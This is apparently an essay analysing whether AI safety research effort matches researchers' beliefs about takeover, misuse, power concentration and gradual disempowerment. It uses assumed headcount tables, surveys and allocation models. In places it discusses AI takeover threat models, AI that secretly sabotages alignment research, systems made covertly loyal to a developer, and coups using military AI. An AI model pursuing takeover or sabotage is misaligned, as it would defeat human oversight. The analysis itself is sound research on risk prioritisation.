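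In this example, we assume that researchers put 30% of their probability on takeover, 30% on misuse or war, 15% on slow structural failure and 25% on other scenarios. These shares are close to the averages in the 2020 survey if part 1 of "What failure looks like" counts as structural. We also assume that technical work splits 80/15/5/0 across the same four scenarios, and we use McAleese's headcount of 600 technical and 500 governance FTE. The table adds a broad and a narrow version of governance work, and we assume the splits for both.

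| Share of belief or effort, in % | Takeover | Misuse or war | Slow structural failure | Other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 30 | 30 | 15 | 25 | |
| Technical work alone | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Governance work, broad version | 30 | 40 | 15 | 15 | |
| Whole field, broad version | 57 | 26 | 10 | 7 | 0.27 |
| Governance work, narrow version | 60 | 35 | 3 | 2 | |
| Whole field, narrow version | 71 | 24 | 4 | 1 | 0.41 |

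In the broad version, for example, takeover receives 600/1,100 × 80% + 500/1,100 × 30% = 57% of the field's effort. That is 27 points more than its share of belief, and the other three scenarios together receive 27 points less than theirs, so the gap is 0.27.

The same 500 people remove almost half of the gap in the broad version and less than a fifth in the narrow one. The disagreement between this view and the view that governance closes most of the gap is therefore about the governance rows of the assignment table.

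On these numbers, governance work could not close the gap completely, whatever topics its people chose. Technical researchers' work on takeover alone makes up 44% of the whole field's effort, compared with 30% of belief, so the gap is at least 0.14. Closing it would take 1,000 governance people instead of 500, with none of them working on takeover.

Working on scenarios other than takeover isn't enough to close the gap either. If all 500 people worked on misuse and war, the gap would be 0.37, because almost no one would be working on structural failure and the other scenarios.

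It is hard to assign people to the scenarios in the "other" column because hardly anyone has written them down. With that column left out and the remaining shares rescaled, the gap is 0.40 for technical work alone. For the whole field, it is 0.21 in the broad version and 0.32 in the narrow one. Governance still closes more than twice as much of the gap in the broad version as in the narrow one.

One reason to expect the broad version is that governance researchers' beliefs differed little from those of technical researchers in the 2020 survey. If governance researchers worked on what they believed in, their effort would be fairly broad. The narrow version can be true only if their effort doesn't match their beliefs either.

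### How many people work on each scenario?

Nobody seems to have published a real assignment table. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader that the organisation had commissioned newer estimates of how many people work on the risks, but these had not come out. He was fairly confident that thousands of people worked on misalignment, and thought many of the other main risks received less attention.

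The most specific published figure concerns power concentration. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar says she knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" trying to reduce the risk that AI concentrates power, and even fewer who do so full time. As of September 2025, she knew of only one public round of grants for this work, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. The $4 million is less than 1% of the roughly $540 million that the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

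A few dozen people, assumed here to mean 40, are less than 4% of a field of 1,100. Yet the experts in the 2025 Delphi study thought power centralisation was about as likely as misalignment to cause a catastrophe. Even allowing for their milder definition of a catastrophe, the difference between a few dozen people and some 600 technical researchers is large.

Some of those few dozen people don't belong in the structural column. Hadshar describes several ways power could become concentrated. In an automated coup, someone uses control of military AI to seize the state, which is misuse. But a government could also come to depend on AI companies for most of its revenue and, without anyone planning it, gradually stop serving citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needs. The number of people working on this second kind of problem must be smaller than the total, but nobody has counted them.

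For many other risks, 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working on them is "in the tens". It thinks only a handful work on how to treat AI systems that might be conscious. Its figure of about 1,000 for alignment and control shouldn't be contrasted with these numbers, because it is based on McAleese's total for the whole field.

These numbers all come from people who know the field well, but not from surveys. They also cover only people who focus on a risk, so they probably leave out a policy researcher who spends two months a year on power concentration. A few hundred such researchers would together do more work on it than the specialists do.

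### Organisations with a structural aim

McAleese's list of organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* allows a rougher check that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the totals. Of its more than a hundred entries, only Formation Research has a label that names a structural risk, "lock-in risk research". More organisations would count if they were classified by what they are known for, though most of these additions are debatable.

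| Organisation | FTE | Reason to count it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation Research | 2 | Studies how values or rulers could become permanent | A ruler can entrench himself on purpose |
| Forethought | 8 | Explores the impact of AI on society | Also studies coups and the speed of AI progress |
| ACS | 5 | Jan Kulveit's group, closely linked to the idea of gradual disempowerment | Also does alignment research |
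| AI Objectives Institute | 16 | Looks at the goals that markets and institutions pursue | Much of its work is on tools for public deliberation |
| AI Now Institute | 15 | Opposes concentrated power in the technology industry | Deals with present harms more than existential ones |
| Cosmos Institute | 5 | Wants AI to preserve human autonomy | Largely supports people who build AI tools |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 5 | Studies conflict between AI systems | Some of those systems would be misaligned |
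| Vincent Conitzer's group and Softmax | 11 | Study how many AI systems interact | McAleese labels both as alignment |

The top three rows are the best candidates and total 15 FTE, a little over 1% of the field. The whole table totals 67 FTE, or 6%. Even this generous figure, which assumes that everyone at these organisations works only on structural scenarios, is well below the assumed 15% of belief.

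On the non-technical side alone, the count ranges from 8 FTE, if only Forethought qualifies, to 49 FTE, or 2% to 10% of non-technical effort. The narrow version of the assignment table has 3% of governance work on structural failure and the broad version has 15%, so the list fits the narrow version better.

The headcount doesn't show whether governance work targets the same scenarios, because most non-technical people work at organisations with general aims. PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI, with 35 FTE between them, campaign mainly because they expect superintelligent systems to escape control. But about 400 of the 489 listed FTE are at places such as the European AI Office, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose names and labels don't show how staff divide their time. If those 400 spent a tenth of their time on structural scenarios,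 the generous figure for the non-technical side would rise from 10% to 18%, which is more than the broad version requires.

### What the papers and laws are about

Another approach is to look at the work itself. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 academic and 383 corporate, and sorted them into eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, and ethics and bias. (The total of 9,439 may count the safety papers twice, which would make their share 14% instead of 12%.)

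Strauss and colleagues split credit for a paper among its authors' institutions. They found that company research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. They also searched every title and abstract for words related to eight areas where AI products could do harm once people use them.

| Area | Academic papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
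| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion, flattery and reward hacking | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these areas account for about 6% of the academic papers and 4% of the company papers. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a concern about existential risk in which the model itself is the source of danger.

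The study uses "governance research" to mean safety and reliability research of all kinds, most of it technical, so it is less direct evidence on governance work than its title suggests. Its sample includes companies and universities but leaves out the think tanks, regulators and campaign groups that make up most of McAleese's non-technical list. The study therefore can't show what share of governance work, in the sense used here, goes to each scenario.

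The study by Strauss and colleagues does support the more limited point that safety research at the leading companies is narrow, even by the standards of critics who care about quite different harms. None of its eight areas is war, power concentration or the loss of human influence, so a researcher could fill every gap it identifies and still do almost no work on structural risks. The study's keyword search is also crude. It counts reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, as a neglected product risk, although this is a standard topic in alignment research.

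Laws and policy documents give a better view of what governance work produces. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the selected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 documents by the risks they cover. Security weaknesses and a lack of transparency were among the most common topics. Risks from interactions between many AI systems were among the least common, as was the category "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", which is close to gradual disempowerment.

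*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), a narrower analysis, had a similar result. It examined 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 and found that system security and robustness came up more often than most socioeconomic risks.

This evidence is about the right subject, but it comes from a skewed collection of documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which classified them with CSET, warns that most of the documents are American, that the majority are federal, and that the language model tended to overestimate coverage. Its *AI Governance Map* also advises readers to ignore the result that "governance failure" was one of the most common topics, which would otherwise count against this view, because the model misapplied the category.

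Legislators also write laws for their own reasons, so AI safety researchers may have recommended measures against gradual disempowerment that no parliament took up. They can't have recommended many, though, because so few people work on the subject. The documents make the narrow version of the assignment table more plausible for the structural column. They are weaker evidence about misuse and war, where governance has a substantial share even in the narrow version.

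### Measures that help in several scenarios

A supporter of governance work can reply that the assignment table misrepresents how policy works, because rules on transparency, audits and whistleblower protection apply to more than one scenario. An audit that checks whether someone has tampered with a model's goals may uncover either a misaligned system or one that its developer has secretly made loyal to himself. Hadshar gives alignment audits as an example of a measure that reduces the risk of both takeover and power concentration. If so, a policy researcher who entered the field because they feared takeover may be working on power grabs without having planned to.

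The reply is right that motives are a poor guide to coverage, and the table can be adjusted for this. The adjustment assumes that half of the narrow version's 60% on takeover goes to general-purpose measures, and that this half divides equally between takeover, misuse and structural failure. Governance work then splits 40/45/13/2, and the gap for the whole field falls from 0.41 to 0.32.

That narrows the gap, but less than the broad version does. Misuse and war now have nearly their full share of effort, so counting more of the audit work toward them would make little difference to the gap. Most of the remaining shortfall is in the "other" scenarios. General-purpose measures might help with these, but it is hard to know without a description of them.

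Giving structural failure an equal share is also generous. Audits and transparency work best when somebody has something to hide, such as a secret loyalty, a failed test or a plan to seize power. In gradual disempowerment, the AI systems may do what their users want. A firm that replaces its staff with AI will probably tell its investors, and an audit would confirm that the systems work as advertised. 80,000 Hours knows of no convincing proposal to stop economic competition from pushing human interests aside like this. Transparency could still help people notice what was happening while they had the power to respond, but someone would have to work out how to respond.

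An audit also finds mainly what the auditors look for. A test for whether a model is scheming against its developer may not show whether the model would help the developer scheme against everyone else. Someone who has power grabs in mind has to write a test for that and persuade a regulator to require it. General-purpose measures therefore reduce the dedicated work a scenario needs but don't eliminate it.

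Some measures help in one scenario and do harm in another. Hadshar notes that a sole AI developer would face no competitive pressure to cut corners on safety, which might make takeover less likely, but it would also give a few people enormous power. More government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. An accurate assignment table would need negative numbers for such cases. If a policy researcher spent a year persuading a government to merge all advanced AI development into one project to end the race, the headcount would include a year of work against takeover but no deduction for making a coup easier.

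## The view that other fields already do the missing work

A headcount of AI safety organisations mostly includes people who say they work on AI safety. But economists have studied automation and inequality for decades, political scientists study coups and the decline of democracies, lawyers study liability and antitrust, and AI ethics researchers study the social harm that AI systems already do. All of these subjects bear on scenarios that technical safety work largely leaves out. On this view, much of the effort gap appears because headcounts miss relevant work that isn't labelled AI safety.

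McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes a few institutes with roots in AI ethics, but it leaves out a labour economist in an ordinary university department, even one who writes only about automation.

This view could be right even if few people in other fields do such work. In the narrow version of the assignment table, 1,100 people supply about 780 FTE of work on takeover, 265 on misuse or war, 45 on slow structural failure and 10 on other scenarios, which leaves a gap of 0.41. If the field had 2,600 people, the 780 FTE on takeover would be 30% of the total, which matches the assumed share of belief. So 1,500 outsiders could close the gap, provided that none of them worked on takeover and they divided their time among the other scenarios in the right proportions. About 140 outsiders working only on slow structural failure would be enough to raise its share to the assumed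 15%. The United States has well over 1,500 academic economists.

Closing the gap completely is unrealistic, because 640 of the 1,500 would have to work on the "other" scenarios, which are largely undescribed. But the totals are small enough that one can't dismiss the view on numbers alone. Its merit depends on whether the outside work is relevant to the scenarios.

### What the field-mapping studies cover

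The best evidence concerns AI ethics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. AI safety has no comparable conference, so they extended an earlier collection of safety papers with work, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The collection ends in July 2025.

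They listed risks and remedies for each field. One of them then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories. They also checked which words appear in one collection but not the other.

| | Mostly in ethics papers | Mostly in safety papers | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Racial disparity, automated decisions that people can't contest, algorithmic management at work, unequal environmental harm | Catastrophic risk, agents that tamper with their reward signals, self-improving systems, collusion between AI agents | Opaque models, bad benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use |
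| Remedies | Involving affected people in design, fairness across overlapping social groups, transparent institutions | Reverse-engineering a model's internal workings, monitoring its written reasoning | Learning human values, auditing and risk assessment, testing for harmful behaviour |

Ethics papers give this view some support, because they cover working conditions and the institutions that use AI much more than safety papers do. Researchers in both fields worry that governments don't coordinate. On governance, ethics researchers mostly ask who is liable and accountable, while safety researchers ask how to keep systems robust and how to prevent misuse of models that anyone can download.

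But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only safety papers try to imagine the world after artificial general intelligence arrives, which counts against this view. Gradual disempowerment and permanent dictatorship are scenarios about such a world. An ethics paper on software that schedules warehouse shifts also deals with power, but in a workplace that still needs human staff.

The ethics and safety fields also have little contact through which findings could pass from one to the other. A language model scored every paper with an available full text on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns, and rated 95.4% of the papers low on both. Only 59 papers both engaged with the other field and built something in common with it, while another 32 mainly attacked it. 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

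The 95.4% is less bad than it sounds, because a paper on one technical method often has no reason to discuss another field. The papers were also hard to score. On those they checked by hand, the researchers' first scores agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement became substantial after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their scores. However, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* points to a similar conclusion using a different method. It examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

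For an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". The search ended in November 2023 and found 2,666 papers, and they added 117 more by following references from 11 influential ones. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give safety as a motive or applied only to one narrow use, and kept 383.

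They sorted the risks in those papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, for example a classifier that fails when its data contain errors. The others, in descending order, were a lack of monitoring, badly specified systems, weak enforcement of control, unsafe exploration by learning agents, deliberate attacks on a model's inputs, changes in the data over time, and undesirable behaviour. They concluded that much safety research deals with faults in present systems and continues an older engineering tradition. They argued that presenting the field as a project about existential risk drives away people who do this work for other reasons.

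This shows that counts of safety organisations miss a lot of people. It doesn't show that those people fill the gap, because all eight types are technical and none covers war, coups or inequality. Counting these researchers would enlarge the technical side, and if their work bears on any existential scenario, that scenario is probably takeover or misuse. The method partly explains the result, since researchers who study wages and automation are unlikely to describe their work as a contribution to safe AI.

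So the mapping studies test the view in one of the four disciplines it relies on. There seems to be no comparable map for economics, political science or law, and the case for those fields rests on the general observation that people in them study relevant subjects.

### What counts as AI safety

If the gap is an effect of labels, it matters who chooses them. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three definitions. The first covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The second restricts the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. The third makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, which looks for hazards in engineered systems such as bridges and aircraft, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce them.

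They argue that the engineering definition excludes other disciplines. Economists and philosophers also want to prevent harm, so calling the field engineering adds something only if methods, rather than aims, decide what belongs. A project that tries to prevent the same harm by other methods is then excluded, however useful it is. Their examples include proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training, and philosophical work on whether intelligent systems would tend to seek power. The definition therefore excludes governance work and some of the arguments that first made people worry about takeover.

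A field's boundaries influence which projects get grants and which experts a government invites when it writes a law. Narrow boundaries could also let a company claim to take safety seriously while ignoring everything that isn't engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rather judge every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent. They want funders to accept proposals that don't mention catastrophe, and AI companies to stop keeping separate ethics and safety teams.

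Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how much work the narrower definitions have excluded. McAleese's count includes hundreds of policy researchers and campaigners, so it doesn't use the engineering definition. They say that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, so even their own broad definition might exclude some research on who should rule and by what right.

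Changing the definition of AI safety also doesn't change the work people do. If a study of biased hiring software is counted as "AI safety", the field grows by one study, but the gap shrinks only if the study makes one of the neglected scenarios less likely. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, however, think many catastrophic risks are "scaled up" versions of harms that social researchers already understand well. Their example is AI that permanently disempowers people by undermining democracy. If they are right, much existing research belongs in the assignment table.

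The boundaries of AI safety research are already shifting in at least one prominent agenda. In April 2025, more than 100 people from AI companies, universities, governments and civil society met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) has three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. Societal resilience is the last subsection under control. The 2026 edition, written after a second meeting in May, makes it a fourth area, on the grounds that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough.

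The new area has three parts:

- Monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, including the systems that companies use only internally, the chips and cloud services on which AI runs, and the origin of AI-generated content.
- Preparation for incidents and recovery from them. This includes incident reporting, AI tools that favour defenders, and plans for biological, chemical and cyber attacks.
- Infrastructure and institutions for AI agents, such as ways to identify an agent, reputation systems and market rules for AI participants.

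The last part describes gradual disempowerment as something better institutions should help avoid, and says existing institutions may not adapt in time. That is an unusual subject for a technical agenda. But much of the area is still monitoring and defence against misuse, and both editions exclude policy research, so neither addresses how a government should tax an economy run by AI agents.

### Which findings about coups would carry over?

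The main objection to this view is that a study can cover the right subject but rest on assumptions that rule out the scenario. Most research on economies and states assumes that firms need workers and that rulers need soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Work on inequality, for example, explains part of workers' share of income by their bargaining power, and a strike gives them power because the employer loses something when they stop working. The dispute is over whether people will keep that kind of leverage.

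Research on coups is a good test of this view, because coups are one route to power concentration and political scientists know a lot about them. The table lists some of the field's well-known findings and what would happen to each if AI systems replaced most soldiers.

| Finding | Why it holds today | If AI systems replace soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Officers tend to join the side they expect to win, so plotters try to look as if they have already won | A coup needs many people to take part or stand aside | Mostly fails, because the forces follow whoever controls their instructions |
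| Rival forces, such as a presidential guard beside the army, make a coup harder | One armed group can resist another | Holds if different people control the systems in each force, and fails if one person secretly controls them all |
| Regimes often fall when troops refuse to fire on crowds | Soldiers have consciences, and relatives in the crowd | Fails, unless the systems can refuse too |
| Coups are very rare in rich, long-established democracies | Researchers disagree about the causes | Unclear, and falsely reassuring if the loyalty of soldiers is one of the causes |
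| Elected leaders can dismantle a democracy by steps that look legal, such as packing the courts | Each step seems too small to resist | The warning signs carry over, but strikes and mass resignations lose much of their force |

Coup research would still help people recognise a power grab in progress, and its finding about rival forces suggests that a state should not let one supplier or one official control all its military AI. The main part that would no longer hold is its account of consent, which explains why many plots collapse and why many rulers never try. A scholar who relied on the historical record would probably underestimate the danger.

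The findings would also stop applying only gradually. Plotters would still have to win over the officers of an army that had automated a tenth of its units. Even a fully automated force might need technicians and the staff of power stations and data centres, who could refuse to cooperate. People who expect automation to take decades can therefore count more of this research towards the missing work than people who expect it within a few years.

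Research that assumes soldiers and workers will stay necessary isn't work on gradual disempowerment, so it doesn't help to close the gap. The assumption could well be correct, in which case the existing research is fine as it stands, but it still wouldn't count towards closing the gap.

If we assume that only a tenth of each outsider's work is relevant, closing the gap would take 15,000 people instead of 1,500, which the social sciences could still supply. But this calculation treats all research time as interchangeable. Another thousand studies of why soldiers obey would not show how to restrain an army without soldiers. Someone has to work out which of the old findings still hold and replace the rest. That job probably falls to the few dozen people who work on AI and power concentration, with help from the small number of economists who study economies without human labour.

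The objection is much weaker for misuse and war. A terrorist with a pathogen is dangerous whether or not the economy needs workers, and a law that makes developers liable for the damage their models do works much the same way in either case. Deterrence between nuclear states also depends more on weapons and perceptions than on the number of soldiers. Outside work on misuse and war should therefore count at a higher rate, and these scenarios make up a larger share of the assumed beliefs than slow structural failure does.

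### Counting outside beliefs as well

Anyone who counts the work of economists, lawyers and ethicists when measuring effort should also count their beliefs. Otherwise the comparison is between safety researchers' beliefs and everyone's effort.

Nobody seems to have asked researchers in these disciplines the question from the 2020 survey. The closest substitute is a survey of AI researchers in general. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries and across universities, industry and government, to answer "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on 3,718 answers, which Karanam and her colleagues sorted by hand.

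Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers and ranked 16th. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control came to 4.0%, power concentration to 3.9% and inequality to 3.8%. Disempowerment (1.0%) and geopolitics, including conflict (0.2%), hardly appeared, though both are among the worries that outsiders would have to share for the view to hold.

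These figures show what share of respondents mentioned each concern, not how likely they thought it was. A respondent who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction may still worry more about fake news, because it is already here. The percentages add up to about 137%, so many answers must have fallen under more than one heading, and the 3.4% who mentioned existential risk may have mentioned other concerns too. The respondents were also AI researchers, who may differ from political scientists as much as they differ from safety researchers. Still, the survey shows that one can't assume outsiders divide their concern the way the safety field does.

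An example shows how much this could matter if the 1,500 outsiders who closed the gap put only 10% of their probability on takeover. The last row also assumes they see a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe, compared with 10% for safety researchers.

| Share in % | Takeover | Misuse or war | Slow structural failure | Other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of all 2,600 people | 30 | 30 | 15 | 25 | |
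| Beliefs of safety researchers | 30 | 30 | 15 | 25 | 0.00 |
| Beliefs of outsiders | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 | |
| Everyone's beliefs, each person counting equally | 18 | 36 | 24 | 22 | 0.14 |
| Everyone's beliefs, weighted by how likely each group thinks a catastrophe is | 28 | 31 | 17 | 24 | 0.03 |

When everyone counts equally, a third of the original gap of 0.41 comes back. The gap nearly disappears again when people who think a catastrophe is unlikely count for less. That weighting makes sense if the aim is to divide the expected risk among scenarios, but it gives little weight to people who doubt that any of these catastrophes will happen, and they have little reason to ask whether their findings would still hold if one did.

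## The view that effort should not match probability

A scenario that is twice as likely as another doesn't necessarily call for twice the effort, because one more researcher may do a lot to prevent the less likely scenario and almost nothing to prevent the more likely one. A field that put every person and dollar where they reduced the risk most could therefore still have a gap between its researchers' beliefs and their effort.

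### The allocation rule

Suppose the benefit of putting an amount of effort x into a scenario is

benefit = probability × stakes × tractability × log x

Stakes are how bad the outcome would be. Tractability is how much of the scenario's risk each doubling of effort removes. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 to 20 researchers helps as much as going from 100 to 200.

The benefit of one more unit of effort is the slope of that curve:

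benefit of one more unit = (probability × stakes × tractability) ÷ x

If one more person would do more good working on misuse than on takeover, then moving someone from takeover to misuse reduces the total risk. In the best allocation no such move helps, so one more person would do the same amount of good on any scenario. That happens only when effort is proportional to probability multiplied by stakes and tractability. Matching effort to probability alone is right if stakes and tractability don't differ between scenarios, or if their differences cancel out.

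The numbers in this example are all assumed:

| | Takeover | Misuse or war | Slow structural failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Stakes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tractability | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Best share of effort | 67% | 20% | 13% |

By the earlier formula, this allocation has a gap of 0.17, although nobody could improve it by moving anyone.

The rule can also be applied in reverse to calculate how much tractability would have to differ between scenarios for the field's present effort to be right. In the narrow version of the assignment table, which rests on assumed shares, takeover gets 71% of the effort and 30% of the belief. With equal stakes, this allocation is best only if work on takeover is about 3 times as tractable as work on misuse or war, 9 times as tractable as work on slow structural failure, and 65 times as tractable as work on the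 "other" scenarios.

A factor of 3 is plausible, since technical researchers can run experiments on existing models and see within weeks whether an idea works, but a factor of 9 needs further argument. Nobody can say how tractable the "other" scenarios are until someone describes them. So the rule shows that a gap can be justified, but justifying the present one would require evidence on tractability that nobody has collected.

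### Where the logarithm comes from, and where it fails

Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived the logarithm from a model of a research area with many separate problems. He assumed that the hardest problems take many times more work than the easiest, that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs all the others. If people solve the easy problems first, each doubling of total effort then brings roughly the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that drug approvals in the United States fit this pattern, because their number has grown roughly linearly while the resources behind them have grown exponentially.

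He also warned that the approximation can fail at the start of a field, where most of the neglected scenarios are. One study he cites found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. With a square root, returns diminish more slowly, and the best allocation is proportional to the square of the product. The shares in the example change from 67/20/13 to 88/8/4, so a moderate advantage in tractability would justify concentrating effort much more.

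Returns can even increase at first. The first people to work on a new scenario have to agree on terms, find data and persuade a funder to take the subject seriously. They may achieve little until there are enough of them to build on one another's work. COVID vaccines are an extreme case. Spending $2 million instead of $1 million would hardly have helped, because neither sum could pay to supply billions of people, but spending $200 billion instead of $100 billion would have made a real difference.

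Increasing returns can reverse the advice to spread people over all the neglected scenarios. Suppose the benefit grows with the square of effort until a new field has 40 people, and a funder can pay for a total of 20 people to work on two equally important scenarios. Ten people on each give 10² + 10² = 200 units of benefit, while 20 people on one give 20² = 400. If the benefit grew with the logarithm of effort instead, the even split would be better. A funder who believes in increasing returns should therefore choose one neglected scenario and build it up to a workable size before starting on another.

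A few dozen people work on power concentration. One more researcher might achieve little, or the next twenty might be the most valuable people in the whole field. Which is true depends largely on whether early work attracts more people. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found the field. It now has hundreds of practitioners.

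### Effort that other people supply

The rule gives the best total for each scenario. What a newcomer should do depends on how far the present totals are from it.

This case uses the products from the example but assumes that 1,000 people are already at work, with 800 on takeover, 150 on misuse or war, and 50 on slow structural failure. Another 100 people now join. The value of the first newcomer is 100 ÷ 800 = 0.125 on takeover, 30 ÷ 150 = 0.2 on misuse or war, and 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 on slow structural failure. The best split of the 100 is 30 on misuse or war, 70 on slow structural failure, and none on takeover, even though takeover is both the most likely scenario and the most tractable.

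Work outside the field changes the answer again. If we assume that arms-control specialists and others already do as much useful work on misuse or war as 200 full-time people would, all 100 newcomers should work on slow structural failure. So even someone who doesn't care whether effort matches belief has to decide how much outside research counts.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, reasoned that the value of a little extra work on a problem depends on how much work people will have done on it in total by the time they need a solution. He compared safety work for human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work for it arriving in 20 to 70 years, and asked a handful of colleagues for estimates. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that late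 arrival would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on early arrival was worth about three times as much, even though it was the less likely case.

The result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. His colleagues' estimates of the ratio of total work ran from 1.4 to 30, and in another version of the model, where early work attracts later work, the late case came out ahead by about half. But the reasoning also applies to slow scenarios. Suppose takeover will receive 10,000 person-years of work before the danger arrives, and slow structural failure will receive 100,000 because it takes decades and AI systems do much of the research. If the products are equal, a year of work today is worth ten times as much on takeover as on slow structural failure.

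### The case for postponing work on slow scenarios

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a general argument for leaving most problems until later. If superintelligent AI is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over and the other problems won't matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve them. Either way, only alignment needs work now. The paper argues that this is right for many problems, but that people should prepare for many others in advance.

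Tom Davidson, a co-founder of the research group Forethought, applies a similar argument to gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he presents as very rough notes. He argues that by the time an AI takeover or a coup becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AI systems or people will be working against any response. With gradual disempowerment, people would have more time to watch it develop, could understand it much better than anyone can today, and could use powerful AI to help deal with it. In the extreme case where everyone stands to lose all power, everyone would have a strong reason to prevent it.

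Davidson also doubts that AI systems would stay slightly misaligned long enough for the slow scenario to unfold. It would take years, during which millions of AI systems, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, could be doing alignment research. If they were reasonably well aligned initially, they would probably make progress, and their successors would make more. If they secretly sabotaged the research, the danger would be an ordinary takeover, which he already considers urgent. He allows for a case in between, where the systems neither help much nor sabotage anything.

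He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved technical alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This claim is about probability, not timing. Someone who accepts it should assign less probability to that scenario, which would shrink the gap between belief and effort without any argument about tractability. His estimate doesn't cover part 1 of "What failure looks like", where the AI systems do pursue the wrong goals.

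Probabilities may also already reflect some of the benefit of waiting. In the 2020 survey, a respondent who expected people to notice slow failure and fix it with AI's help would therefore have given it a low probability as the cause of a catastrophe. Anyone who then cuts its share of effort because people can fix it later is partly counting the same reason twice.

Another reason to wait is that a threat may be far off. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) writes that people who work on a distant threat may pick the wrong threat or the wrong remedy, or do something that others would have done anyway with better tools. He calls this problem nearsightedness. He thought that specific research done too early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

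But Ord argued that some kinds of work should come early. Correcting a field's direction helps more the sooner it happens, as does training and recruiting people. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end doesn't speed it up much. He thought that early work on growing a field or correcting its direction could be worth ten times as much as the same work later. On his account, it makes sense to postpone designing detailed taxes for an economy run by AI, but not training a few economists who could design them.

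### Whom would the later AI serve?

The plan to wait depends on having capable AI that helps people keep their influence. Kulveit replies that nobody should assume such an AI will faithfully represent ordinary people. The more capable a system is, the more likely it is that a large company or government, rather than an individual, built it and shaped what it is aligned to. By then, weaker AI systems will also have spread through companies and governments and made the people in them matter less. An AI that served each person would first require a large shift of power to individuals.

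In a reply below *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit's side described two possibilities for a government's AI. It may be aligned to the state as an institution, in which case officials end up approving decisions that none of them really controls. Or it may be aligned to a particular person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people.

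Davidson's question is a good one for the early stages, when officials still understand the systems and can replace them, but it is weaker later on. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a government whose officials realise they no longer understand the AI behind key services well enough to change it successfully. An honest assistant might not help much either. It could tell a citizen that the government needs radical reform but decline to advise on how to achieve it, because its developer had trained it not to help anyone destabilise a government.

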